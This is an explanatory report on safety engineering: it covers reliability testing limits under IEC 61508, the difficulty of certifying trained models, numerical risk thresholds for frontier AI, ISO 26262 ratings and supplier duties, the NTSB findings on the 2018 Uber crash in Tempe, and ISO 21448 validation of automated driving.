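At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so demonstrating a target of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single machine. Ladkin applies the same mathematics to each SIL. The table shows the failure-free operation needed to demonstrate the least demanding end of each range at 95% confidence, with the years calculated from his hours.

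| SIL | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Years for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 342 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 |

A common target failure rate for critical aircraft systems is one in a billion, which is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

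Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine several ways to shorten the test and find that none is enough for software of this kind:

- **Testing many copies.** Their example requires a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.
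- **Extrapolating from repairs.** Developers can remove faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 faults had to go, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show itself.
- **Voting between versions.** Several teams write the same program and the majority answer wins. This would work if the versions failed independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence predicts.

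Testing works much better for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. The reactor's trip needs about 1,500 failure-free demands to demonstrate a failure probability of 0.002 at 95% confidence. Real emergencies would take 15,000 years to produce that many demands, but engineers can run them in an afternoon by feeding simulated pressure readings to the trip's computer. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that where such tests are possible, doing only what the standard requires can miss a chance to reduce risk.

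Cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible since the 1990s. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini welcome this but say that the main doubt is now about other matters, such as whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is reliable. Reliability targets have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target at the Sizewell B power station twenty years earlier.

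### Why a trained model is harder

Suppose the company replaces the 8-bar threshold with a model trained to recognise a dangerous reaction from temperature, pressure and stirrer readings. The model might be safer, because it could learn that a stopped stirrer is a warning sign, which the simple trip doesn't detect. The company still has to show that the model misses no more than 2 in 1,000 dangerous events.

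The same testing formula applies to a trained model and to handwritten code, but the other evidence needed when testing falls short is different. The model's errors are systematic, so a second copy given the same readings would normally make the same mistake. Many of the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends for software, such as coding standards and static analysis (checking code without running it), can find errors in the program that runs the model but are little help in checking whether the model has learned the right pattern.

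Trained models also weaken a subtler argument for good practice. Littlewood and Strigini point out that careful work is mainly evidence that a program may contain no relevant faults, rather than evidence of any particular failure rate. A short program that compares a pressure with a threshold could plausibly have none. Developers of a model that judges complicated patterns usually expect it to make some mistakes, so they can't argue that it is probably perfect. Bishop suggests defining software levels by the number of dangerous faults that remain, but it isn't clear what would count as one fault among millions of learned parameters.

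Test results are evidence only about the conditions sampled. Ladkin strictly requires test inputs to have the same distribution as inputs in future use. In one of his examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing without jamming would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours the program ran successfully.

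The reactor's history will contain few dangerous events, so most of the model's 1,500 tests must come from simulation. If the simulator's designers assume that liquid A reacts as soon as it arrives, none of the simulated tests will include a build-up of A after the stirrer stops. The model could pass every test and still have the same flaw as the original trip. If its training data came from the same simulator, that outcome is quite likely.

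When a model is retrained, its earlier test hours also can't simply carry over to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair to a conventional program can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failure. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in many places at once.

### Integrity levels for AI

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats the control system as a black box whose required SIL depends on the consequences of its errors. If the reactor needs a SIL 2 trip, it needs one whether the trip contains a threshold or a neural network. This seems right, but setting the required level for an AI system is easier than determining what the developer must do to reach it.

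In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, Diemert and colleagues (2023) propose rating the complexity of the AI's task by how varied its inputs are and how far its outputs are from being fully determined. They combine that rating with the ordinary SIL to produce an "AI-SIL", which determines how demanding the development and testing must be. A model that reads one gauge would need less work than one that interprets video, even if their failures were equally harmful.

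This is a sensible way to allocate effort, and Bishop's point about program size supports putting more of it into harder tasks. But an AI-SIL has the same weakness as an ordinary SIL, and there is less experience of using it. Developers would need data connecting the recommended techniques with failure rates in real use before they could treat the level as a probability.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) calls for tests on inputs unlike those in the training data. Such tests would help the reactor's engineers find out what their model does after a stirrer failure. But the engineers could not work out the missing probability from these tests without also knowing how often unfamiliar conditions occur.

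High integrity requirements have so far kept AI out of some railway roles, such as detecting obstacles on the track, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The paper also finds that current standards do not fully address the problems specific to AI. Requiring a high SIL protects passengers from a system whose safety nobody can yet justify. It could also delay a system that would be safer than the one in use, and a SIL alone can't show which is happening.

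### Numerical thresholds for advanced AI

SILs apply to a particular function in a particular setting. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models instead use *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous capabilities a model might have and trigger stricter safeguards when it has them. These thresholds are often vague about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because "severe public safety risks" specifies neither a quantity of harm nor a probability.

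The main argument for quantifying risk comes from older industries. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) surveys five of them and credits risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Graydon and Holloway's objection applies here too, because those industries changed in many other ways at the same time. Where experts disagree about likelihoods, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities. These make the disagreement visible, but they are still judgements rather than measured rates.

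*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal, for common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For deliberate misuse, it estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. It then adds up the results for different kinds of attack and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

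As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of cyberattack, 1% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to $200 million, so the model adds $150 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model, since people can remove the safeguards from a model they download.

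Their results differ by type of risk. For cyberattacks, they can model the harm, but they describe their inputs as illustrative. Their estimate of existing damage, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose checking whether a new model breaks the previous trend in the rate of progress, which doesn't require estimating harm.

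The largest gap between the AI case and the reactor calculation concerns the safeguards. The company knows its trip can fail on at most 0.002 of demands, and it can test the trip against simulated ones. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions limit harm. The testing formula also assumes that inputs arrive without regard to where the flaws are, but attackers search for flaws and can repeat whatever works. A safeguard that blocks 1,500 ordinary harmful requests could fail every time against someone who has found the right wording.

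Shared numbers could still improve the division of control. Anterola and colleagues observe that developers often rely on private internal tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A shared calculation would let an auditor challenge a particular input, such as the assumed number of attempts, but it could also give false confidence. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong.

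Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define a catastrophic risk by its size: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes no tolerable frequency for such an event, a figure the reactor's owners had to settle before they could calculate anything. If nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a very strict target, Littlewood and Strigini would accept a less strict one for some systems, at least at first, as long as people openly treat the choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

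## Carmaker, supplier and driver in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts the IEC 61508 lifecycle to the car industry. Unlike the chemical company in the earlier example, which buys one pressure trip for a known location and trains the people who work beside it, a carmaker builds the same design hundreds of thousands of times, buys many of its electronic systems from other companies and sells the cars to the public. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The current edition, from December 2018, covers all road vehicles in series production except mopeds.

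ISO 26262 divides the engineering work between carmakers and suppliers in some detail. It also relies on drivers, who have not agreed to this and may not know about it.

### From a function to a fleet

Suppose a carmaker wants to offer lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the work starts with an *item definition*. An item is the system, or combination of systems, that provides a function of the whole vehicle. For lane centring, the item might include a camera, a computer and the link to the steering.

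In the hazard analysis, engineers pair each possible malfunction with a driving situation, such as "steering stops in a bend on a main road". For each combination that could hurt someone, they write a *safety goal*, for instance that a fault in lane centring must not take the car out of its lane. They then turn the goals into requirements and assign them to parts of the item.

These early steps can produce dozens of requirements. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied them to a generic system for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and derived five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements. Some requirements apply to the lane sensors and the power supply, and others to the sensors that monitor the driver's attention.

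Development then proceeds at the system, hardware and software levels until somebody formally releases the item for production. Release is a bigger step than starting up a single reactor, because any mistake left in the design goes into every car. The company must also plan for production, operation, service and decommissioning. For example, a factory has to aim the camera correctly, and a garage that replaces the windscreen has to aim it again.

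The boundary of the item has become harder to draw. Ward (2024) points out in *Developments in ISO 26262* that the standard dates from a time when braking and steering were separate systems. In newer cars, a few central computers run many functions, and Ward asks what now counts as the item. If lane centring shares a computer with the music player, its engineers have to show that a fault in one can't disturb the other.

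### How the driver lowers the rating

Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how common the driving situation is) and controllability (how likely the driver is to prevent the harm).

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
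| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. ISO 26262 sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. An event needs only ordinary quality management if its total is lower or if any rating is zero, as when nobody is injured.

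If lane centring fails in a bend, the car could hit oncoming traffic, so severity is S3. Most journeys include bends, so exposure is E4.

1. If the driver could rarely recover in time, controllability is C3. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.
2. If nearly all drivers would feel the car drift and steer it back, controllability is C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is ASIL B.

The electronics, the fault and the possible crash are the same in both cases. Only the assumption about the driver differs, and it lowers the requirements by two levels, from ASIL D to ASIL B. Engineers can then use less demanding development methods, and the checks on their work are weaker. At ASIL D, the functional safety assessor must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority over release. At ASIL B, the standard only recommends an assessment, and the assessor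 can be anyone other than the person who did the work.

A carmaker can reasonably count on the driver up to a point, because drivers often correct small faults. A carmaker that ignored this would have to treat many minor functions as strictly as brakes, which would make cars more expensive and could delay features that prevent crashes.

The rating is hard to justify. Under the standard's guidance, C1 means that more than 99% of average drivers or other road users can avoid the harm, and C2 means that 90% to 99% can. By the testing formula from the previous section, a carmaker would need about 300 drivers in a row to recover to show 99% with 95% confidence, and it could properly surprise each driver only once. In practice, the carmaker is likely to rely heavily on expert judgement.

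A C1 rating implies a failure rate of roughly one in a hundred for an untrained member of the public, which HSE uses for plant operators only in its best case. This suggests some caution, although the two measures differ: ISO's guidance concerns the share of drivers who can cope, while HSE's figures concern failures per demand.

A carmaker also saves money by choosing a lower rating, and the definitions leave room for interpretation. SAE International, an engineering body, has published separate guidance to make the ratings more consistent. ISO 26262 itself requires the most independent type of reviewer for every hazard analysis, whatever ASIL results from it. This is sensible because otherwise a rating that was too low would also make the review that might catch it less independent.

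Unlike a SIL, an ASIL is a qualitative rating of a hazard, with no target failure probability for the safety function as a whole. It determines how much care the developers must take. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures.

### What the companies owe each other

IEC 61508 largely leaves the division of duties between companies to contracts. ISO 26262 also sets requirements for the relationship between customer and supplier, mainly through a *development interface agreement*, which the two companies draw up before the supplier starts the safety work.

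For lane centring, the agreement between the carmaker and the camera supplier would name the person responsible for safety at each company. It would list the activities each will carry out, the documents they will exchange and the targets the camera must meet. It would also specify how the supplier reports a safety problem and who decides what to do about it. If the camera can't detect lane markings against a low sun, the supplier may learn this first, but only the carmaker knows how the car will respond.

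Such an agreement makes it harder for either company to assume the other has done the analysis, but only if both understand the list the same way. A supplier can deliver every agreed document even though neither side has asked the right question. Ward still sees companies treating the standard as a checklist.

Within each company, a *safety manager* plans and coordinates the safety work, makes sure that others carry it out, and may delegate tasks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) also has clauses on safety culture, competence and the handling of safety anomalies. The clause on anomalies is new in the second edition.

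Like IEC 61508, the standard requires audits and functional safety assessments. It also has *confirmation reviews*, which examine key documents such as the hazard analysis and the safety plan. The standard's term for all three kinds of check is *confirmation measures*.

The *safety case* uses the evidence to make a structured argument that the item is acceptably safe for its stated use. Whoever releases the item for production should base the decision on this argument and the results of the checks. As in IEC 61508, the quality of the decision depends on whether they are free to refuse.

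ISO 26262 also allows companies to divide a demanding requirement between redundant parts, each developed to a lower ASIL, if the parts are sufficiently independent. For example, two headlights developed to ASIL A can together satisfy an ASIL B requirement for light, but not if one blown fuse puts out both. The suppliers of the separate lamps may be unable to discover the shared fuse, so whoever designs the combination has to check that the lamps are independent.

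### Parts built on assumed requirements

Many suppliers develop a part before they have a customer for it. A chip company can't wait for a carmaker's hazard analysis, and it wants to sell the same chip for steering, brakes and airbags. ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. Its developer doesn't know the final vehicle, much as the developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know every product that will contain it.

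Consider a supplier that develops an electric steering unit in this way:

1. The supplier assumes a use and a set of safety requirements. It might assume that the unit must never steer by itself, at ASIL D, and that it may switch off after a fault because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand.
2. It develops and tests the unit against these assumptions and records them for customers.
3. A carmaker carries out its own hazard analysis and derives the real requirements for its car.
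4. The carmaker compares these with each of the supplier's assumptions. If one doesn't hold, somebody must change the unit or the car, or the carmaker must choose another part.

This arrangement saves much repeated work and makes clear what the supplier can't know. Its weak point is the comparison in step 4. An "ASIL D" label on a steering unit means little if one of the assumptions behind it doesn't hold in the car. Redmill's objection to the "SIL 3 pump" applies here too, and Ward complains that people use the term ASIL too readily without its context.

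The assumption that a driver can turn the wheel is easy to overlook because it was true of almost every car for a century. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) compared lane centring with power steering, steer-by-wire and hydraulic brakes, and considered how the safety analysis of such systems might need to change when an automated driver operates them. A steering unit can therefore need new requirements even though nobody has altered it.

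### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

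| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar (a laser sensor) switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
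| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over, at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

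Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the danger remained after the delay, the system braked hard only when that could prevent the collision completely, not when it could only make the collision less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, Volvo's system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that a standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

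The operator was the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. The situation looks controllable in ISO 26262's sense, at least for someone watching the road.

It looks much less controllable to someone waiting for a warning from the car. The system gave none during the 4.4 seconds in which it kept reclassifying the pedestrian, or when it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it was too late to stop, because full braking from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds. The operator could have prevented the collision only by noticing the danger before the system detected the emergency.

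She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, about as long as an attentive driver would have had to react.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. The others were the pedestrian's crossing, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of vehicle testing.

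Uber's decisions had made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras in the cars faced the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no separate safety department, and its head of operations also had a safety manager's duties.

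The crash shows why ISO 26262 separates these roles, though not that the standard failed, since it applies to vehicles in series production. Removing the second person changed an assumption the car's safety depended on. Under a lifecycle like ISO's, somebody would have had to analyse the effect of that change, and someone outside operations would have had to check the analysis. Uber later set up a safety department independent of development and testing, put two people back in each car and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing.

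### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The Tempe operator seemed suited to the job. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired or impaired.

The NTSB attributed her distraction to *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving a system without making it fully reliable can therefore make the person monitoring it less likely to catch the failures that remain. Drivers will keep watching if they have to correct lane centring every few minutes, but may stop after a year without trouble.

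In one of the cited studies, a 1993 laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers carried out manual tasks on a simulator while automation monitored another system for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was consistently reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. They monitored it well when they had no other task. The Tempe car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, but one laboratory result can't explain what its operator did that night.

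That experiment also suggests that the NTSB's general conclusion, that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, is a little too broad. People can monitor it for a while if they have nothing else to do. But a supervising driver usually has a distraction within reach, and staying attentive is easier in a short experiment than on every commute.

Uber's records suggest that the problem went beyond one person. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The true number could be much higher, because Uber mostly checked recordings only after somebody reported a problem. These operators were paid staff who knew a camera was pointing at them. The NTSB also found that private owners' inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

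Crash investigations can't show how often supervision works, because nobody investigates the cases where a driver takes over and avoids an accident. They do reveal a gap in the way engineers use controllability. A test with alert volunteers measures whether drivers can respond to a failure, but not whether drivers on the road will be watching when it happens. If 99% of attentive drivers could recover but a third of drivers were not attentive, the C1 rating would be badly wrong.

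Brewer and colleagues treat a disengaged driver as possible foreseeable misuse, particularly in cars that steer and control their speed but need constant supervision. An engineer who accepts this can't simply assume in the hazard analysis that the driver will take over. The car has to help ensure that the driver does, for instance by monitoring the driver's gaze. Uber's later test cars sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

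That helps, but a system that keeps the driver attentive is itself part of the protection. It can fail or be too easy to fool, so it needs its own safety requirements, which is why Becker and colleagues wrote some for driver-awareness sensors. This adds back some of the engineering work that the driver's presence had saved.

### When there is no driver

If nobody in the car can steer or brake, no driver can control the hazard, though other road users may still be able to get out of the way in some situations. Where they can't, the controllability rating becomes C3, and the lane-centring fault that was ASIL B with an attentive driver becomes ASIL D. Brewer and colleagues also find that a hazard's ASIL can depend on the level of automation.

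Removing the driver also requires a different design. Driver assistance can often respond to a fault by warning the driver and switching itself off, which engineers call *fail-safe* behaviour. Without a driver, switching off the steering at 60 mph is dangerous. The car needs *fail-operational* systems, which keep working after a fault long enough for the car to stop somewhere suitable. These usually require backup power, computing and steering, along with evidence that one fault can't disable both the main system and its backup.

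The higher ASIL makes this demand visible, which is a strength of the method. But the scale stops at D, so a hazard already rated ASIL D gets no higher rating when the driver is removed, even if drivers used to prevent a good share of the accidents. Drivers could also react to things the engineers had not listed, such as a strange noise, smoke or a mattress in the road. A carmaker that removes the driver has to replace that general alertness too, and an ASIL gives it little guidance on how.

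### The third edition

ISO is working on a third edition. In January 2024, Ward thought publication was likely in the last quarter of 2027. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing and certification company UL, also gave 2027 as the expected year. In July 2026, the consultancy Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* gave the second quarter of 2028.

Omnex expected the formal draft to go to a vote at the end of 2027, but voting began a year earlier. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), the draft of the part on supporting processes, went out for a 12-week ballot on October 14, 2026, and ISO opened the vote on the hardware part the same day. Publication in 2027 may be possible again, although many comments could still delay it. For now, the 2018 edition remains the published one.

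In the new structure, the part now called "Concept phase" becomes "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. The draft on supporting processes still covers the interfaces between companies that develop a system together. Omnex lists the handover between car and driver, including driver monitoring and confusion about who is in control, among the gaps for the committees to address.

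Like the 2018 edition, the drafts address hazards from malfunctioning electronics and exclude "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. The Uber car reported no sensor or system failure on its last trip. It discarded the pedestrian's track, delayed braking and left the emergency to its operator because its designers had built it to do so.

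## ISO 21448 and harm without any failure

ISO 26262 covers faults that make a vehicle depart from its intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 covers harm that the intended function can cause without any fault. ISO began work on it in 2016 and published a preliminary version in January 2019, mainly for driver assistance. The first full edition followed in June 2022 and covers every level of automation up to driverless cars.

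ISO 21448 applies to systems, such as emergency braking and automated driving, whose safety depends on understanding their surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms. It doesn't cover airbags, because engineers already have trusted ways to design and test them.

ISO (2022) accepts in the standard's introduction that the weaknesses it covers could be called systematic faults. IEC 61508 classes a bad specification as a systematic fault, but the remedy here is different. A good chemist could have written the correct requirement for the reactor's trip, but nobody can list every object, light level and human movement that a car will meet. A camera that performs poorly in the dark may also be the best available, in which case there is no mistake to correct.

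### Weak specifications, weak performance and misuse

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or error in what the developers asked for. For example, a car can't respond to an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either can remain harmless for years until a *triggering condition* activates it.

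Harm usually requires further circumstances. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, gives the example of a vehicle whose designers have not provided for covered kerbs. Snow hides a kerb and the vehicle drives over it, but people get hurt only if they are standing close by, for instance at a bus stop.

ISO 21448 covers series-production vehicles, so it would not have applied to Uber's test car, but its terms fit the Tempe crash well. Leaving out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk was an insufficiency of specification. The system also could not classify the woman consistently, which looks more like a performance insufficiency. Her crossing with a bicycle was the triggering condition.

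The operator's inattention was *indirect misuse*, which makes the car's dangerous behaviour harder to control but doesn't cause it. *Direct misuse* can trigger the behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car ignores a stop sign. Developers have to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse of both kinds.

ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers, and *feature abuse*, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A driver who dozes off is misusing the system, while one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the attention monitor is probably abusing it. Excluding abuse limits the carmaker's duties under the standard but does not show that the risk is small, because abuse can be just as foreseeable as misuse.

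A more basic difficulty is that ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that what society demands, what engineers intend and what they write down can all differ. An engineer who reads only the specification can't find the gaps in it.

### A pedestrian at dusk

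Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a function that steers, accelerates and brakes in town while the driver supervises. The table shows how each of the standard's nine working clauses applies to that function.

| Clause | Work | For this function |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and design | Town streets, up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path; at most one such event per 10 million km |
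| 7 | Find weaknesses and triggering conditions | The camera can miss a dark coat against a dark background |
| 8 | Modify the function | Add an infrared camera, or restrict the function to daylight |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Choose the tests, routes and distances |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Track tests with dummies in dark coats at measured light levels |
| 11 | Search for unknown scenarios | Long drives on varied streets |
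| 12 | Evaluate the result | Recommend for or against release |
| 13 | Watch the function in use | Investigate reports of missed pedestrians |

A modification changes the specification, so the team goes back to clause 5 and repeats the work. Adding an infrared camera, for example, could introduce new weaknesses, such as mistaking a warm exhaust pipe for a person.

Under clause 6 of ISO 21448, engineers drop a dangerous behaviour from the analysis if people can generally control its effects or if it would injure nobody. Every other dangerous behaviour needs an acceptance criterion. Engineers don't assign ASILs, and they don't drop a hazard because the situation is rare. Putze and colleagues think this can be seen as a step back from the finer ratings of ISO 26262. This first filter usefully keeps rare dangers in view, but the phrase "controllable in general" could let engineers drop a hazard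 that a small share of drivers can't handle.

### From an acceptable risk to a test distance

An *acceptance criterion* is a limit on how much risk may remain. ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify one. A carmaker can reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, show that the new system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones, or show that it prevents more harm than it causes. It can also compare the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. These approaches can give different limits for the same car.

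A *validation target* is a test result that would support the claim that the car meets the criterion. For the pedestrian function, the carmaker might derive one like this:

1. It decides to tolerate one serious injury to a pedestrian per 200 million km.
2. It estimates that when the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the driver also fails to step in one time in ten, and that half of those cases end in serious injury. One event in 20 therefore seriously injures someone.
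3. The car may fail to brake 20 times as often as the tolerable injury rate, which is once per 10 million km.
4. At 95% confidence, the formula used for SILs requires about three times that distance, or 30 million km without a single event.

A hundred test cars driving 300 km a day would need 1,000 days to cover the required 30 million km. Without a supervising driver to rely on in step 2, the car would be allowed to fail only once per 100 million km, and the test would grow to 300 million km. Supervision by a driver cuts the required testing by a factor of ten in this example, much as a good controllability rating lowers an ASIL.

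An annex to the standard contains a similar calculation and treats the probabilities in step 2 as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that these probabilities depend on the system under test. This dependence is a serious problem for a supervised car, because drivers watch less closely when the automation rarely fails. They also note that several behaviours can lead to the same type of injury. If the car can also hit pedestrians by swerving, the allowance has to be divided between the two rates.

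A car that fails once per 20 million km is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 30 million km without an event. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that if an event occurs, the team can't simply drive further, because extending a failed test makes it too easy for a bad system to pass. Depending on how serious the event could have been, the team has to modify the car and then start a new test. A team that decides at the outset to allow one event needs about 47 million km.

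Averaging over the total distance can also hide the dusk problem. Suppose 5% of driving happens at dusk, and the car misses pedestrians only then, once per million km. Over all its driving, that is one event per 20 million km, which meets the criterion, but the rate at dusk is ten times the accepted average. ISO 21448 helps here by also requiring that no known scenario could lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users. Developers can also split the overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes.

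Splitting can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path at dusk once per 10,000 km, and the carmaker assigns the whole allowance to these encounters, the car can miss at most one such pedestrian in 1,000. Showing that takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or somewhat more because the encounter rate is an estimate. A team could stage those encounters on a track, but only with pedestrians who look and move in ways the team has thought of.

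Betschinske and colleagues assess ten approaches to shortening road tests. They find that all ten have substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and that none fully replaces driving on real roads. This negative result is fairly convincing because the research was funded by the supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests. At higher levels of automation, the test distances calculated from risk become infeasible. The paper quotes a draft of another ISO document, which suggests that about as much road testing as for supervised cars "seems appropriate" for cars that drive themselves but can call on a driver. That amount is based on what companies can do rather than on the risk calculation.

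### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in daylight | Area 2: a dark coat at dusk |
| Unknown | Area 4: situations nobody has considered, which the car would handle | Area 3: situations nobody has considered, which it would not |

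*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, as the standard's original contribution. Developers can't give a current example because identifying a scenario moves it to area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. A woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road may have been an area 3 scenario for Uber's developers until the crash.

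Two kinds of work shrink the hazardous areas. Searching turns unknown hazards into known ones, so area 3 shrinks and area 2 temporarily grows. Improving the car then moves scenarios from area 2 to area 1. For example, the dark-coat scenario moves to area 1 if the infrared camera reliably detects dark coats. Restricting the function to daylight also addresses that scenario, as long as something prevents drivers from using it at dusk.

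*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios. It doesn't measure safety, because risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. Pedestrians in dark coats at dusk could account for more injuries than a thousand scenarios that each happen once a decade. A team that reports finding and fixing 500 scenarios has therefore said little about the remaining risk.

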